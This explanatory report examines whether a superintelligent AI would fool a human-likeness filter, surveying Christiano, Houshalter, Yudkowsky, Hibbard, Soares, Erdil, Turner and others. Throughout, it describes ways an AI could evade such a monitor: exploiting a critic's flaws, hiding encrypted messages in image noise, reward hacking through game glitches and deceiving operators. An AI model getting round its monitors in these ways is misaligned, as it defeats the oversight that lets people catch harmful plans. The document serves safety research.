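# Would a superintelligent system fool a human-likeness filter it was never trained to defeat?

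## What a human-likeness filter is and what the question asks

A human-likeness filter is a proposed AI safety measure that discards any output of an AI system, such as an answer, a plan or a piece of code, that a human would have been unlikely to produce. It uses a critic, a model that has learned from examples to estimate how likely it is that a given output came from a human. Only outputs that score above a set threshold reach the user.

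The filter is meant for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Humans cannot vet such a system's plans directly, since the most dangerous plans may be the ones they are least able to follow. The filter instead checks whether a human might have come up with a plan, which is easier to judge than whether the plan is safe. A system limited to things humans might do could still cause plenty of harm, as humans do, but it could not use abilities no human has, such as writing a paragraph that takes over the reader's mind.

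The critic is also a learned model, and learned models have flaws. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, make absurd mistakes on pictures designed to fool them. A far more capable system might find outputs that fool the critic in the same way. People disagree about whether it would do so even if its training had never rewarded it for fooling that critic.

### Where the idea comes from

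Two early proposals for such a filter, from 2015 and 2016, resemble the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a way to produce realistic data. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into data, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from a collection of real photographs rather than from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate the current fakes from the real pictures and adjusting the generator so that its next fakes score higher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* proves that, if the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, the distribution of fakes eventually matches that of the real data exactly, and the discriminator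 gives every picture a probability of one half. The proof does not cover real networks, which don't meet these conditions.

*Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, points out that a GAN's discriminator is used only during training. Afterwards, people use the generator by itself. In a human-likeness filter, the critic keeps running after training, while the system is in use.

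In *Mimicry and meeting halfway* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano adapted this contest to the problem of keeping powerful AI under control. He was trying to combine two ways of steering an AI. In maximisation, the AI looks for whatever a human would rate most highly, which is reasonable as long as the AI is too weak to fool the human. In mimicry, the AI does what the human would have done, which suits an AI powerful enough to imitate a person well. Christiano thought real systems might be able to manipulate a user but not yet imitate one. He therefore proposed that the human meet the AI halfway by doing the task in a way that is easy to copy.

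The scheme involves Hugh, the human overseer; Arthur, the AI system; and Eva, a second AI that acts as the evaluator. In each round Hugh and Arthur attempt the same task, such as writing an explanatory document of a given quality, and Eva tries to tell whose output is whose. Hugh must always do the task properly while trying to pass for Arthur. Arthur has no notion of the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. This still pushes him towards doing it, because Hugh never fails and Eva can tell success from failure, so a botched document would reveal which output was Arthur's. The rounds continue until Eva can no longer tell the two apart, Hugh cannot do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur cannot look like Hugh.

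Once Arthur is in regular use, the game is rarely played. Arthur proposes an action, and it usually goes ahead. Occasionally, either at random or because another system flags a possible mistake, the action is paused and the game is played. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's proposal, questions Eva to learn how she will judge, and chooses his own action. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is Hugh's and which is Arthur's. She receives +1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong, and Arthur receives the opposite. Arthur chooses every action to do as well as possible in the game, assuming it will be played.

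Christiano thought the scheme was safe mainly because it doesn't reward Arthur for any effect on the outside world. Hugh would almost never do something catastrophic, so a catastrophic action is strong evidence that Arthur produced it, provided Eva is intelligent enough to foresee the catastrophe. Arthur therefore has a reason to avoid such actions. Christiano mentions the filter only in a parenthesis, where he suggests that the people in charge can also reject any action that Eva thinks Arthur probably produced.

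A critic like Eva learns whatever happens to separate the human examples from the others, which may have nothing to do with safety or anything else its designers care about. Christiano's companion post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives the example of a video game in which the human player, Hugh, sometimes collects a star and the AI cannot learn to do so. Eva may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy her may chase stars and end up with very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score by other means. Christiano suggests that Hugh notice the rule and stop collecting stars, so that Eva has to find some other difference.

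### The AI that pretends to be human

*The AI That Pretends To Be Human* (Houshalter, 2016), posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 2 February 2016, proposed a similar design in which the filter was more central. Houshalter had earlier suggested limiting an AI to as little computing power as a task required, but had come to doubt that this was enough, since a superintelligence might still have extraordinary abilities with little computing power. Making the AI behave like a human seemed a more direct way to achieve the same goal.

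The design uses two AIs. The first looks for a solution that it predicts a human judge is more likely than not to accept, and it stops looking for a better one once it finds one. Houshalter wanted this "satisficing" because a search for the best possible answer has no natural end. The first AI also aims to make the solution look like a human's work. The second AI estimates the probability that a human produced what it sees. It assumes the solution is correct, so that solving a problem humans find very hard does not by itself count as a sign of machine authorship. Houshalter also gave the second AI more computing power than the first, to keep the first from gaining a slight edge and exploiting it. As in Christiano's scheme, the test need not actually take place, as long as the first AI acts as though it will.

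Houshalter argues that the filter would catch inhuman plans because a superintelligence gives itself away when it uses its powers. If the first AI slipped a mind-altering message or a hidden program into its answer, the second would recognise at once that no human could have written it. A comment under the post imagines humans judging whether a tool was made by a chimp or by a human pretending to be one. A spear with a neatly knotted cord fails because chimps don't know how to tie knots, and a steel spear fails immediately. A stick with a slightly sharpened end passes, but it matters little who made it, because the judges receive only a sharpened stick either way. The comparison favours the filter, though, because its judge understands both chimps and humans far better than any chimp does.

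One commenter in the discussion suggested a threshold that would discard any solution a human would have had less than a 1% chance of inventing. Another worried about the critic itself, observing that the images that score highest with a GAN's discriminator are not very natural.

### Inputs that exploit a critic's flaws

The standard illustration of that worry is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, in a direction they calculated from the classifier itself. The classifier then labelled the panda a gibbon, with high confidence. The researchers likened such classifiers to a Potemkin village, because a classifier can do very well on pictures that occur naturally and fail badly on pictures that hardly ever would. Superintelligent plans are a long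 way from anything a critic is likely to have seen in training, so this is the kind of failure to worry about.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model go wrong. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers the same definition but admits that the field has never settled on one. Under this definition, the attacker can make a large change to an existing input or no change at all. Goodfellow counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model could describe only as "material", because he deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model. The same photograph would not have qualified if a shopper had taken it without that aim, even though the model would have made the same mistake.

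The shopper's picture is as bad for a filter as Goodfellow's. It therefore makes sense to call any output an adversarial input if it scores high because of the critic's flaws and not because it is human-like, no matter who or what produced it. "False accept" is a broader term for any output that passes the filter without being human-like in the way that matters, whether by design or by accident. Some false accepts exploit no flaw in what the critic has learned. One example, from the discussion under Houshalter's post, is an AI that encrypts a message with a stranger's public key and hides it in the least significant bits of an image, where it looks like the random noise expected there.

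Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reject as a long-term solution any safety method that depends on a system's inability to think of a particular strategy. This would rule out a filter that works only because the system can't think of a way to fool it. It is harder to say whether a human-likeness filter depends on that inability, because a system might be able to find a trick and still never look for one.

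### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

Arguments about fooling the critic often slide between situations that differ in what pushes the system towards a high score.

In one arrangement, used in GANs, developers train the system against the critic by adjusting its parameters so that its outputs score higher. Training reinforces any flaw that raises the score, even if the system has no representation of the critic. With enough rounds of training, a system can find such flaws without being superintelligent.

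In another, the system has never trained against the critic but knows that one will check its output, and tries to pass. It has to find the critic's flaws by reasoning or experiment, and its success depends heavily on how much access it has. Goodfellow describes a range of access, from an attacker that knows everything about the model, including its parameters, to one that knows nothing. In between, an attacker may know the task or be able to submit trial inputs and see the outputs. The system's motive can also vary. A commenter defending Houshalter's design stresses that its first AI would value imitating humans for its own sake. A system with some other goal might try to pass only because failing would keep it from reaching that goal.

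In the last arrangement, the system is neither trained to pass the filter nor trying to. It does its task, and the filter discards outputs that score too low, so any false accept is an accident. Discarding still exerts some selection pressure, because the outputs that remain are the high-scoring ones. Selection pressure is how strongly a process favours high scores, whether by training, by searching or by discarding the rest.

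Christiano's and Houshalter's proposals both give the system a reason to fool the critic. In Christiano's, Arthur's job is to deceive Eva, and a sufficiently clever Arthur could play well the first time. In Houshalter's, the first AI does everything it can to seem human. This report's question is about the other cases, where the system either wants to pass but has not practised on this critic, or does not care about passing.

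"Never trained against the critic" is ambiguous. It may mean only that this critic is new to a system that has trained against many others. Such a system could have learned a general skill at pleasing critics, and that skill might carry over to the new one, as skills often do to tasks that were not in training (capability generalisation). The system could also have learned reward hacking, which is getting a high score from a grader without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. Taylor and colleagues describe a learner that is rewarded by a video game's score and switches to exploiting glitches when it discovers that they earn more points than playing properly. If a system has a long history of reward hacking, we can't assume that it hasn't learned to fool critics just because this one is new.

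The stricter reading is that the system has never trained against any critic. The clearest case is a pure imitator, a model that learns only to predict what a human would do or write next, by comparing its predictions with what people actually did. It may be hard to keep critics out of training, however. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano observes that when a system cannot match a human exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates the target. The most obvious fix is to have it maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour, but that brings a critic back into training. Another option is to let the system depart from an imitator but penalise it for going far, usually using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

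People give three main answers to this question. Some say yes, because a system that can solve almost any hard problem can also find a critic's flaws without special training. Others say no, because a system that has never been rewarded for finding those flaws has no reason to look for them. A third group says it depends on how capable the critic is relative to the system, since a critic of similar ability might catch what a much weaker one would miss.

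## The case that a superintelligent system would find the flaws anyway

People who expect a superintelligence to get past the filter don't think it would need any training in doing so. They think it would treat the critic as one more part of the world to understand and plan around. Their argument has four premises:

1. The critic is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from.
2. A system that models the world well enough can also model the critic, and so predict which outputs will pass.
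3. If passing the filter helps the system get what it is after, its ordinary planning will search for outputs that pass.
4. That search doesn't require any earlier practice on this critic.

If all four are true, a superintelligent system will find false accepts whenever they serve its purposes better than outputs that really are human-like.

Most of this case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Yudkowsky is the main defender of the claim that critics fail on inputs unlike their training data. Soares argues that a capable planner will exploit whatever is useful to it, even if it has never practised doing so. The AI researcher Ege Erdil adds that a model of human behaviour can also model human judges. They were mostly writing about other designs, and some of their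 points apply to a human-likeness filter better than others.

### Hibbard's smile recogniser

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that superintelligent machines should love humans. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines as their source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machines had been doing. The recogniser is a critic that judges happiness instead of human authorship.

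In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence might cover the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human. He said it would certainly not mistake molecular smiley faces for real smiles, since people can easily tell them apart. He also complained that the chapter attacked an idea he had moved beyond in a 2004 paper, where he replaced the fixed recogniser with one that kept learning, guided by whether people agreed with its judgements. In his summary of the dispute, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accuses Yudkowsky of contradicting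 himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006 that the recogniser determines what the AI pursues, so the AI would not reject the recogniser's code because the results seem foolish. They seem foolish only to people who wanted something else. While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so the programmers never teach it that these don't count as smiles. Once it can make them, correction comes too late, because the vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns.

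In an email of 12 June, Yudkowsky argued that telling two pictures apart is trivial, because their pixels differ, but that classifying them as someone wants requires information that isn't in the pictures. Suppose an AI learns from three smiles labelled positive and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled negative. One rule that fits these labels accepts only human smiles, and another accepts smiley faces as well. Which rule the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others.

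Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) calculates how many possible rules there are for sorting images into smiles and non-smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each rule labels every image as one or the other, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Without inductive bias, a learner would need to see every possible image with its label before it could settle on one rule.

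Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army, though he never found its source and says it may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

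Hibbard answered on 15 June that humans broadly agree on what counts as human, and that no one thinks a molecular smiley face does. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as people do, provided that agreement with people reinforced its learning.

In Hibbard's original design, a fixed recogniser would determine the AI's rewards, so it wouldn't help if the AI later learned what people meant by a smile. His newer design relies on human agreement, but it needs a way to recognise that agreement, which the AI could exploit. Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say that hydrogen atoms are happy. Hibbard also did not explain how human agreement would guide the AI in situations people had never encountered.

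Yudkowsky showed that the labels allow a bad rule, but not that a learner would adopt one. Neural networks have since proved better at learning vague human concepts from examples than many people expected in 2008. A critic may therefore be accurate well beyond its training data, but given the altered panda, it would be rash to assume that the critic is accurate everywhere a superintelligence might look.

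Hibbard's recogniser is a harder case than a human-likeness filter for two reasons. First, his AI gets more reward for every additional smile, whereas a plan that has passed the filter gains nothing from a higher score. Second, developers know which outputs came from humans, so they can keep retraining the critic without having to decide difficult cases, but they have no such record of whether a strange new object counts as a smile.

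*Magical Categories* raises another problem that better recognition wouldn't solve. Even if the recogniser classified every human facial expression as Hibbard would, a superintelligence could satisfy it by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser would correctly identify the smiles, but they were only a stand-in for happiness.

### Yudkowsky's hopes for distinguishers

Yudkowsky has sometimes been much more hopeful about critics than this dispute suggests. In a short note on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed using a distinguisher to check whether a computer simulation of a human brain is faithful. A distinguisher is a critic that looks for relevant differences between the simulation and the real brain. He guessed that a powerful AI would probably find such differences easily if they were really important. He called the approach promising and said the success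 of adversarial training in neural networks gave him hope that it would work in practice.

He could think of three ways it might fail:

- The developers might ask for a simulation with no differences that the AI knows about, and the AI might in effect manage not to know about the inconvenient ones.
- A limited AI that tests only small groups of neurons might miss errors that add up, such as ones that give the simulated person an 80% chance of schizophrenia.
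- An equally smart adversary might always be able to tell a simulation from a brain, in which case the test would reject good simulations along with bad ones.

The schizophrenia example has a close parallel in a human-likeness filter. A critic that evaluates a long plan one step at a time might rate every step as human and miss that no human would attempt the whole plan. If the critic can always tell the system from a human, the filter discards everything, which makes it useless but not dangerous. Retraining the critic too well could cause this.

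Yudkowsky argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but that an AI humans merely can't tell from a human offers no protection against harms humans can't detect. One of his examples is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. If a discriminator like the one in a GAN does the checking, he thought, it must be at least as smart as the generator, and people must have some reason to trust it.

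### Modelling the critic

Yudkowsky and Hibbard agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smile. It could presumably also work out which outputs a human judge would accept.

Erdil gave a reason to expect this even of an AI that learns only from human behaviour. He made the argument in an online debate that grew out of a disagreement over what a search for the most face-like possible image would find. He considered a model that learns how likely people are to do each thing in each situation. Because judging is one of the things people do, such a model should also be able to learn which actions would look human to human evaluators.

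Erdil described how someone could do this deliberately. They would use a model P of human actions to score the outputs of a second model Q, then adjust Q to maximize its expected score. Q would learn what people would think is best, which may differ from what is best. Erdil thought it plausible that an AI trained to act like humans would end up with such strategies even if nobody intended it.

He did not expect the same of an AI that learns to draw faces. Such an AI could in principle fool people by modelling their judgement, but human judgement is far more complicated than a face, so training would favour simply drawing the face. An AI trained to act like a human, however, has to learn about human judgement anyway, so deceiving the judges takes little extra work.

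His opponent replied that AIs trained to copy human players of the video game Minecraft had shown no sign of this, and that developers could test more advanced AIs in sealed simulations. Minecraft is weak evidence, because an AI can copy a player's moves without knowing much about how people judge one another. A better objection is that Q becomes deceptive because its training rewards it for impressing P, whereas a pure imitator's training doesn't reward it for actions that only look human. Erdil makes a good case that an imitator could learn to fool judges, but a weaker case that it would.

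A critic also differs from a human judge in that it is a neural network with its own mistakes, and a system could understand people perfectly without knowing what those mistakes are. To learn them, it would need some access to the critic, or a similar one it had built to practise on. A superintelligence might manage either, but its developers could try to withhold the access or information it needs.

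A pure imitator might still be capable enough to try to fool the filter. In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation often takes more ability than outperforming the original. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He thought an AI that could pass a strict test of human-likeness would probably be smarter than any human on Earth.

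### Finding flaws without practice

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that an AI will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most impressive feats. Similarly, humans landed on the moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. Soares thinks abilities carry over because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. If he is right, an AI could become good at fooling critics by becoming good at other things.

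Soares's *Truth and Advantage* (2023) imagines developers who don't want an AI to notice that the Earth is round. At first they can feed it the writings of flat-earthers. Later the AI learns trigonometry and how shadows work, and acquires a map that includes the ancient cities Alexandria and Syene. It can then compare shadows in the two cities to work out that the Earth is round, and even how large it is. The developers can't prevent this by training against early versions of the belief, because none of the knowledge it relies on is about the shape of the Earth. They also can't remove trigonometry without crippling the AI. An AI that understands statistics, machine learning and human psychology could find a critic's flaws in the same way.

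Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) applies this to AIs that developers have trained not to deceive. Habits of thought that are harmless by themselves, such as looking at a problem from a different angle, may combine into a way of deceiving the operators. Soares illustrates this with a story about a laboratory AI, though he admits its details are unlikely.

There is also some direct evidence that attackers don't need practice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, points out that human researchers have carried out many "zero-shot black-box" attacks, which fool a model without earlier attempts on it or access to its inner workings. A superintelligence might be more creative than those researchers, although the essay adds that it would not be omnipotent.

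The moon landing supports Soares's argument less than it seems to. Evolution never trained anyone to build rockets, but engineers tested many of them, and plenty blew up. For a system trying to fool the filter, a lack of feedback is likewise a much bigger obstacle than a lack of training. If the system can see which of its outputs the filter discards, it can run tests of its own. Otherwise, it may have to succeed on its first attempt against a network it has never seen, and a failed attempt could alert the people in charge.

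### Where the motive comes from

The argument also needs the system to have some reason to get past the filter.

Hibbard's AI has that reason by design, because the recogniser supplies its rewards. Soares argues that an AI can get such a motive from its other goals even if nobody builds it in. Deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve many things, and in *Truth and Advantage* Soares calls this a fact about the world, not about the AI. Developers can try to make it false, keep the AI from noticing it or keep the AI from taking advantage of it. He thinks the first is as hard as solving the whole problem of AI alignment. The other two work against the AI's intelligence, which he thinks consists largely of noticing truths and finding ways to use them.

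A system with goals in the outside world needs its plans to pass the critic, since a discarded plan achieves nothing. But it can often pass honestly, by proposing something a human might have proposed. It has a reason to fool the critic only when such a plan would serve its goals noticeably worse than one the critic would otherwise reject. That is most likely on tasks beyond human ability, which are the tasks people would most want a superintelligence for.

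Soares expects AIs to have such goals because of how humans evolved. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it produced people who enjoy food and sex rather than people who care about spreading their genes, and they invented condoms once they were clever enough. He thinks generally intelligent minds tend to develop the same methods of thinking but could use them to pursue almost any goal. He therefore predicts that the good behaviour an AI learned in training will fail when its abilities increase suddenly, which he calls the "sharp left turn".

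Christiano answered the comparison with evolution in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2018 critique. He argued that evolution involved no effort to ensure that humans would care about their genes once they became intelligent, whereas AI developers can create situations that separate the goal they want from other goals, and can use an AI nearly as smart as the new one to guide its training. He compared this to breeding animals for docility, and thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed a docile race of superhumans using only basic methods known today. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will do by themselves and how much under human supervision. Its author is mostly pessimistic.

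Yudkowsky and Soares restated their view for a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). At least one reader has since asked MIRI how it would answer Christiano's point about breeding, and complained that they found no reply in the book's online resources.

One of the book's online supplements, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, describes a hypothetical actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She doesn't become drunk, because that would make her predictions worse. In the same way, a language model that learns to predict people's writing needn't think like any of them. Its human-like behaviour hides whatever produces it, and nobody knows what that is.

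The comparison is a good reason not to trust a system just because its outputs pass a human-likeness filter. It is much weaker evidence that an imitator would try to fool one. If the actress changed a drunk's words to please a critic, she would predict them less accurately, and the training that made her good at predicting would discourage that. The supplement also mentions that developers now train language models to do more than predict, such as to give answers that another AI model rates highly. Those models have already trained against a critic, so they are not pure imitators.

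*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar distinction. According to the paper, an AI is more likely to exploit a model that checks its work if its training rewards it for doing so, or if it has become aware of its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the AI's goal has little to do with the checker's verdict. A pure imitator starts out in that position. To show that it would fool the filter anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to explain how learning to predict people gives it goals that the filter obstructs.

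## The case that a system never trained against the critic has no reason to look

People who expect a superintelligence to leave the critic alone mostly accept that it could find the critic's flaws, but they doubt that it would look. Searching takes effort, and a system has no reason to search unless the result matters to something it wants. Researchers have made similar arguments about goal-pursuing agents, image generators and pure imitators.

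These arguments all assume that getting past the critic serves none of the system's goals. They therefore apply best to a system that does its task while a filter discards some of its outputs. They offer much less reassurance about a system that was never trained against the critic but knows about it and wants its outputs to pass.

### Caring about the grade

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker published an essay criticising a common design for AI agents. One part of the agent, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, rates them. The developers try to make the actor care only about high ratings. In their example, people want an AI to make diamonds, so they give it a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Turner and Baker argue that this AI is trying to find plans the grader rates highly, not to make diamonds, and that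 once it is capable enough, the highest-rated plans it finds will exploit the grader's mistakes.

They compare this to a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she can change what he cares about. She could make him an "evaluation-child," who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or a "value-child," who cares about working hard and behaving well.

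At first the two boys behave alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them, and the best plans he can think of involve doing his schoolwork. As he comes to understand her better, his model of her includes her crush on his gym teacher, which makes her rate any plan involving the teacher a little too highly. He works slightly less and spends more time near the gym teacher. When he is much more intelligent, he works out exactly how she evaluates plans and finds that if he writes a strange sequence of runes on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

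Value-child could become just as intelligent and discover the same trick, but it would be no use to him, because writing runes on a blackboard isn't working hard. In a second essay, Turner describes value-child's first day at school with his new values. His friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that he will daydream about it in maths class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He notices something that would keep him from working and avoids it, without ever looking for the plan he would rate most highly.

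Turner and Baker explain evaluation-child's behaviour with the optimizer's curse. Ratings contain errors, so anyone who picks the highest-rated of many options tends to pick one that is overrated, and more options make this worse. The effect is usually mild. Someone choosing between three research projects while in a bad mood might pass over the best one, but the mistake is unlikely to do serious harm. The curse is most severe for an AI that searches all possible plans for the highest rating, because one of those plans probably breaks the grader.

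They don't think a better grader would help much. Evaluating a plan is often easier than making one, but not if the planner knows how the evaluation works and designs the plan to defeat it. In the second essay, Turner was about 95% confident that people would not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they would not even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the actor.

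Whether this is reassuring about a human-likeness filter depends on what the system wants. Christiano's Arthur and Houshalter's first AI both want to pass as human, so they are versions of evaluation-child. Turner and Baker's reasoning suggests they would eventually beat the critic. A system that only wants to make diamonds, and doesn't know or care about the filter, would have no reason to study it.

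Many real systems might fall in between, because an AI that cares about diamonds still needs its plans to get past the filter. Suppose value-child may study only with his mother's written permission, and she often refuses by mistake. He has a reason to learn her weaknesses, even though he doesn't value her approval in itself. Turner and Baker were writing about graders that supply an agent's goal, so their argument doesn't rule this out.

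Turner also distinguishes between using a grader to train an AI and making the AI care about the grader. Developers can reward an AI whenever it touches a diamond without making it want rewards, because the rewards only strengthen whatever habits of thought came before them. If he is right, even a system trained against a critic may not want a high score. It could still have learned to exploit the critic's flaws without knowing it, as a GAN's generator can.

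### Whether value-child is any safer

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that an AI with the right values would avoid the problem, but asked how anyone would produce one. A powerful AI selects its actions very carefully, however it thinks. If the people trying to influence what it selects for get this slightly wrong, it will select just as carefully for the wrong thing. The mother might accidentally produce "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah saw no obvious reason why mistakes in an AI's values would be less harmful than mistakes in a grader.

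Turner answered that values don't need to be perfect. An agent that wants high ratings searches for the grader's errors, so a single bad enough error can ruin the outcome. In his view, values influence decisions when particular situations activate them, and the agent doesn't search for their weak points. He imagined two people fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expected that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an AI that cared about evaluations of diamonds would not.

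Shah worried about bigger errors than a preference for pink. Developers might reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which leads to diamonds at first and later to a universe covered in quartz. He also said a grader can have errors as long as it is robust enough that the AI in question can't exploit them.

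Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, thought that Turner had hidden the conflict without removing it. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI that values diamonds, but the two have different ideas of what a diamond is. The AI then makes something it sees as a brilliant new way to make diamonds, while the programmer thinks it has exploited a loophole. An AI that tries to avoid being fooled will avoid only what it considers a trick, and its programmer may disagree about what counts as one. Byrnes added that Turner's criticisms seemed to apply only to simple graders that never change.

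After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He explained that he objects only to agents that optimise mainly or solely for the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he isn't a "grader-optimizer" unless his only goal in life is to find the plan he would rate as most fun. This answers Byrnes's point about graders in general, but it doesn't help if an AI's idea of a diamond is wrong.

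Neither Shah nor Byrnes shows that an AI with slightly wrong values would look for flaws in a human-likeness critic. The AI that makes quartz cares no more about the critic's output than one that makes diamonds. But its developers would want to stop it, and if they used the filter to do so, the AI would have a reason to get around it. Shah's and Byrnes's objections matter because it may be hard to build an AI whose goals the filter never obstructs.

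An agent can also come across a flaw without looking for one. One commenter noted that the more plans a person considers, the more likely they are to find an unusually good one, and also to find one that fools them into doing something terrible. Turner replied that such a person still isn't a grader-optimizer, since they don't want to be fooled. He also accepts that somebody else could deceive value-child by controlling what the child sees.

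### The most face-like image

A dispute about pictures of faces raised the question of whether an AI has to search for high scores at all. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed what she saw as gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. The argument holds that human values are so complicated that an AI will learn them slightly wrong, with disastrous results. Grace answered that faces are complicated too, yet machine learning handles them well. The website This Person Does Not Exist generates pictures that look like real people, without leaving out features such as noses.

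Soares objected that these pictures look normal only because nobody has asked for the most face-like image possible. An image that made a face recogniser respond as strongly as possible would probably not look like a human face.

One commenter called this confused because people don't use image generators that way. Setting all of a GAN's random input numbers to zero gives the picture at the point of highest probability. When the commenter tried this with StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN that generates faces, the result was an ordinary face.

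Another commenter replied that people who want something especially good aren't looking for the most probable output. A language model assigns the highest probability to an essay of a single word, or of the same word repeated if the length is fixed. Someone who wants an excellent essay will instead look for the one that scores highest for quality. The scoring must then stay accurate under a determined search for high scores, which is much harder than recognising typical essays.

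Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who also debated Erdil about deceiving human judges, defended Grace's comparison. He pointed to diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise from a random image. To match a picture to a caption, they combine a model of what realistic images look like with a recogniser that steers the result towards the caption. Giving them more computing power makes the pictures more realistic, not more extreme. Older programs such as DeepDream instead adjusted images to get the strongest response from a recogniser, and the results were often bizarre. Cannell thought an AI could plan the way a diffusion model makes pictures, by generating realistic sequences of events that lead to a desired outcome.

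Cannell therefore thought that Soares had chosen the wrong example of failure. A grotesque face corresponds to an unrealistic plan, which would not work. The dangerous case is a realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when someone asked for a happy human. This could happen if a very powerful generator were paired with a recogniser too weak to tell good outcomes from bad ones. His remedy was to keep improving the recogniser along with the generator.

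If Cannell is right, the system would rarely produce bizarre outputs that exploit the critic in a human-likeness filter. But the filter would not help against his realistic corpse. A harmful plan that a human might have thought of is human-like, so the filter should let it through.

Erdil replied that people avoid maximising a recogniser's score because they know that doing so would fail, as he had argued. Image models work well as long as they stay close to the pictures they learned from. A model of human actions that did the same would be limited to what humans might think of, and would make human mistakes. Cannell answered that a planner could learn from simulated experience instead of human examples, and so come up with plans that no human would. But a human-likeness filter is supposed to discard those plans, so making the system more useful in this way would put it in conflict with the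 filter.

The commenter who had brought up essays suggested training an image model on everything except faces, then using a face recogniser to steer it towards producing one. This would test what happens when people want something outside a model's experience. The commenter predicted that a good face would be difficult or impossible to get, and that the attempts would look weird and nightmarish. Plans beyond human ability are also outside a system's experience, so developers who wanted them would have to steer the system in the same way.

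Erdil also thought pictures were a misleading guide because mistakes in them do little harm. In a recorded conversation about Grace's essay, he guessed that one or two in a million pictures from the website would look very unrealistic. Developers can use those mistakes to improve the model, but if a mistake could be catastrophic, a low average error rate isn't enough. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace, but not because of her arguments.

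Cannell makes a good case that a generator can be powerful without searching for a critic's flaws. The argument applies if the filter only discards outputs and never steers the system towards higher scores. The system must also generate outputs without regard to the filter, rather than choose among them in order to pass. Someone could use a diffusion model to generate thousands of candidates and pick the one most likely to fool a particular critic, even though the model itself doesn't maximise anything.

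### Imitators that have no use for the world

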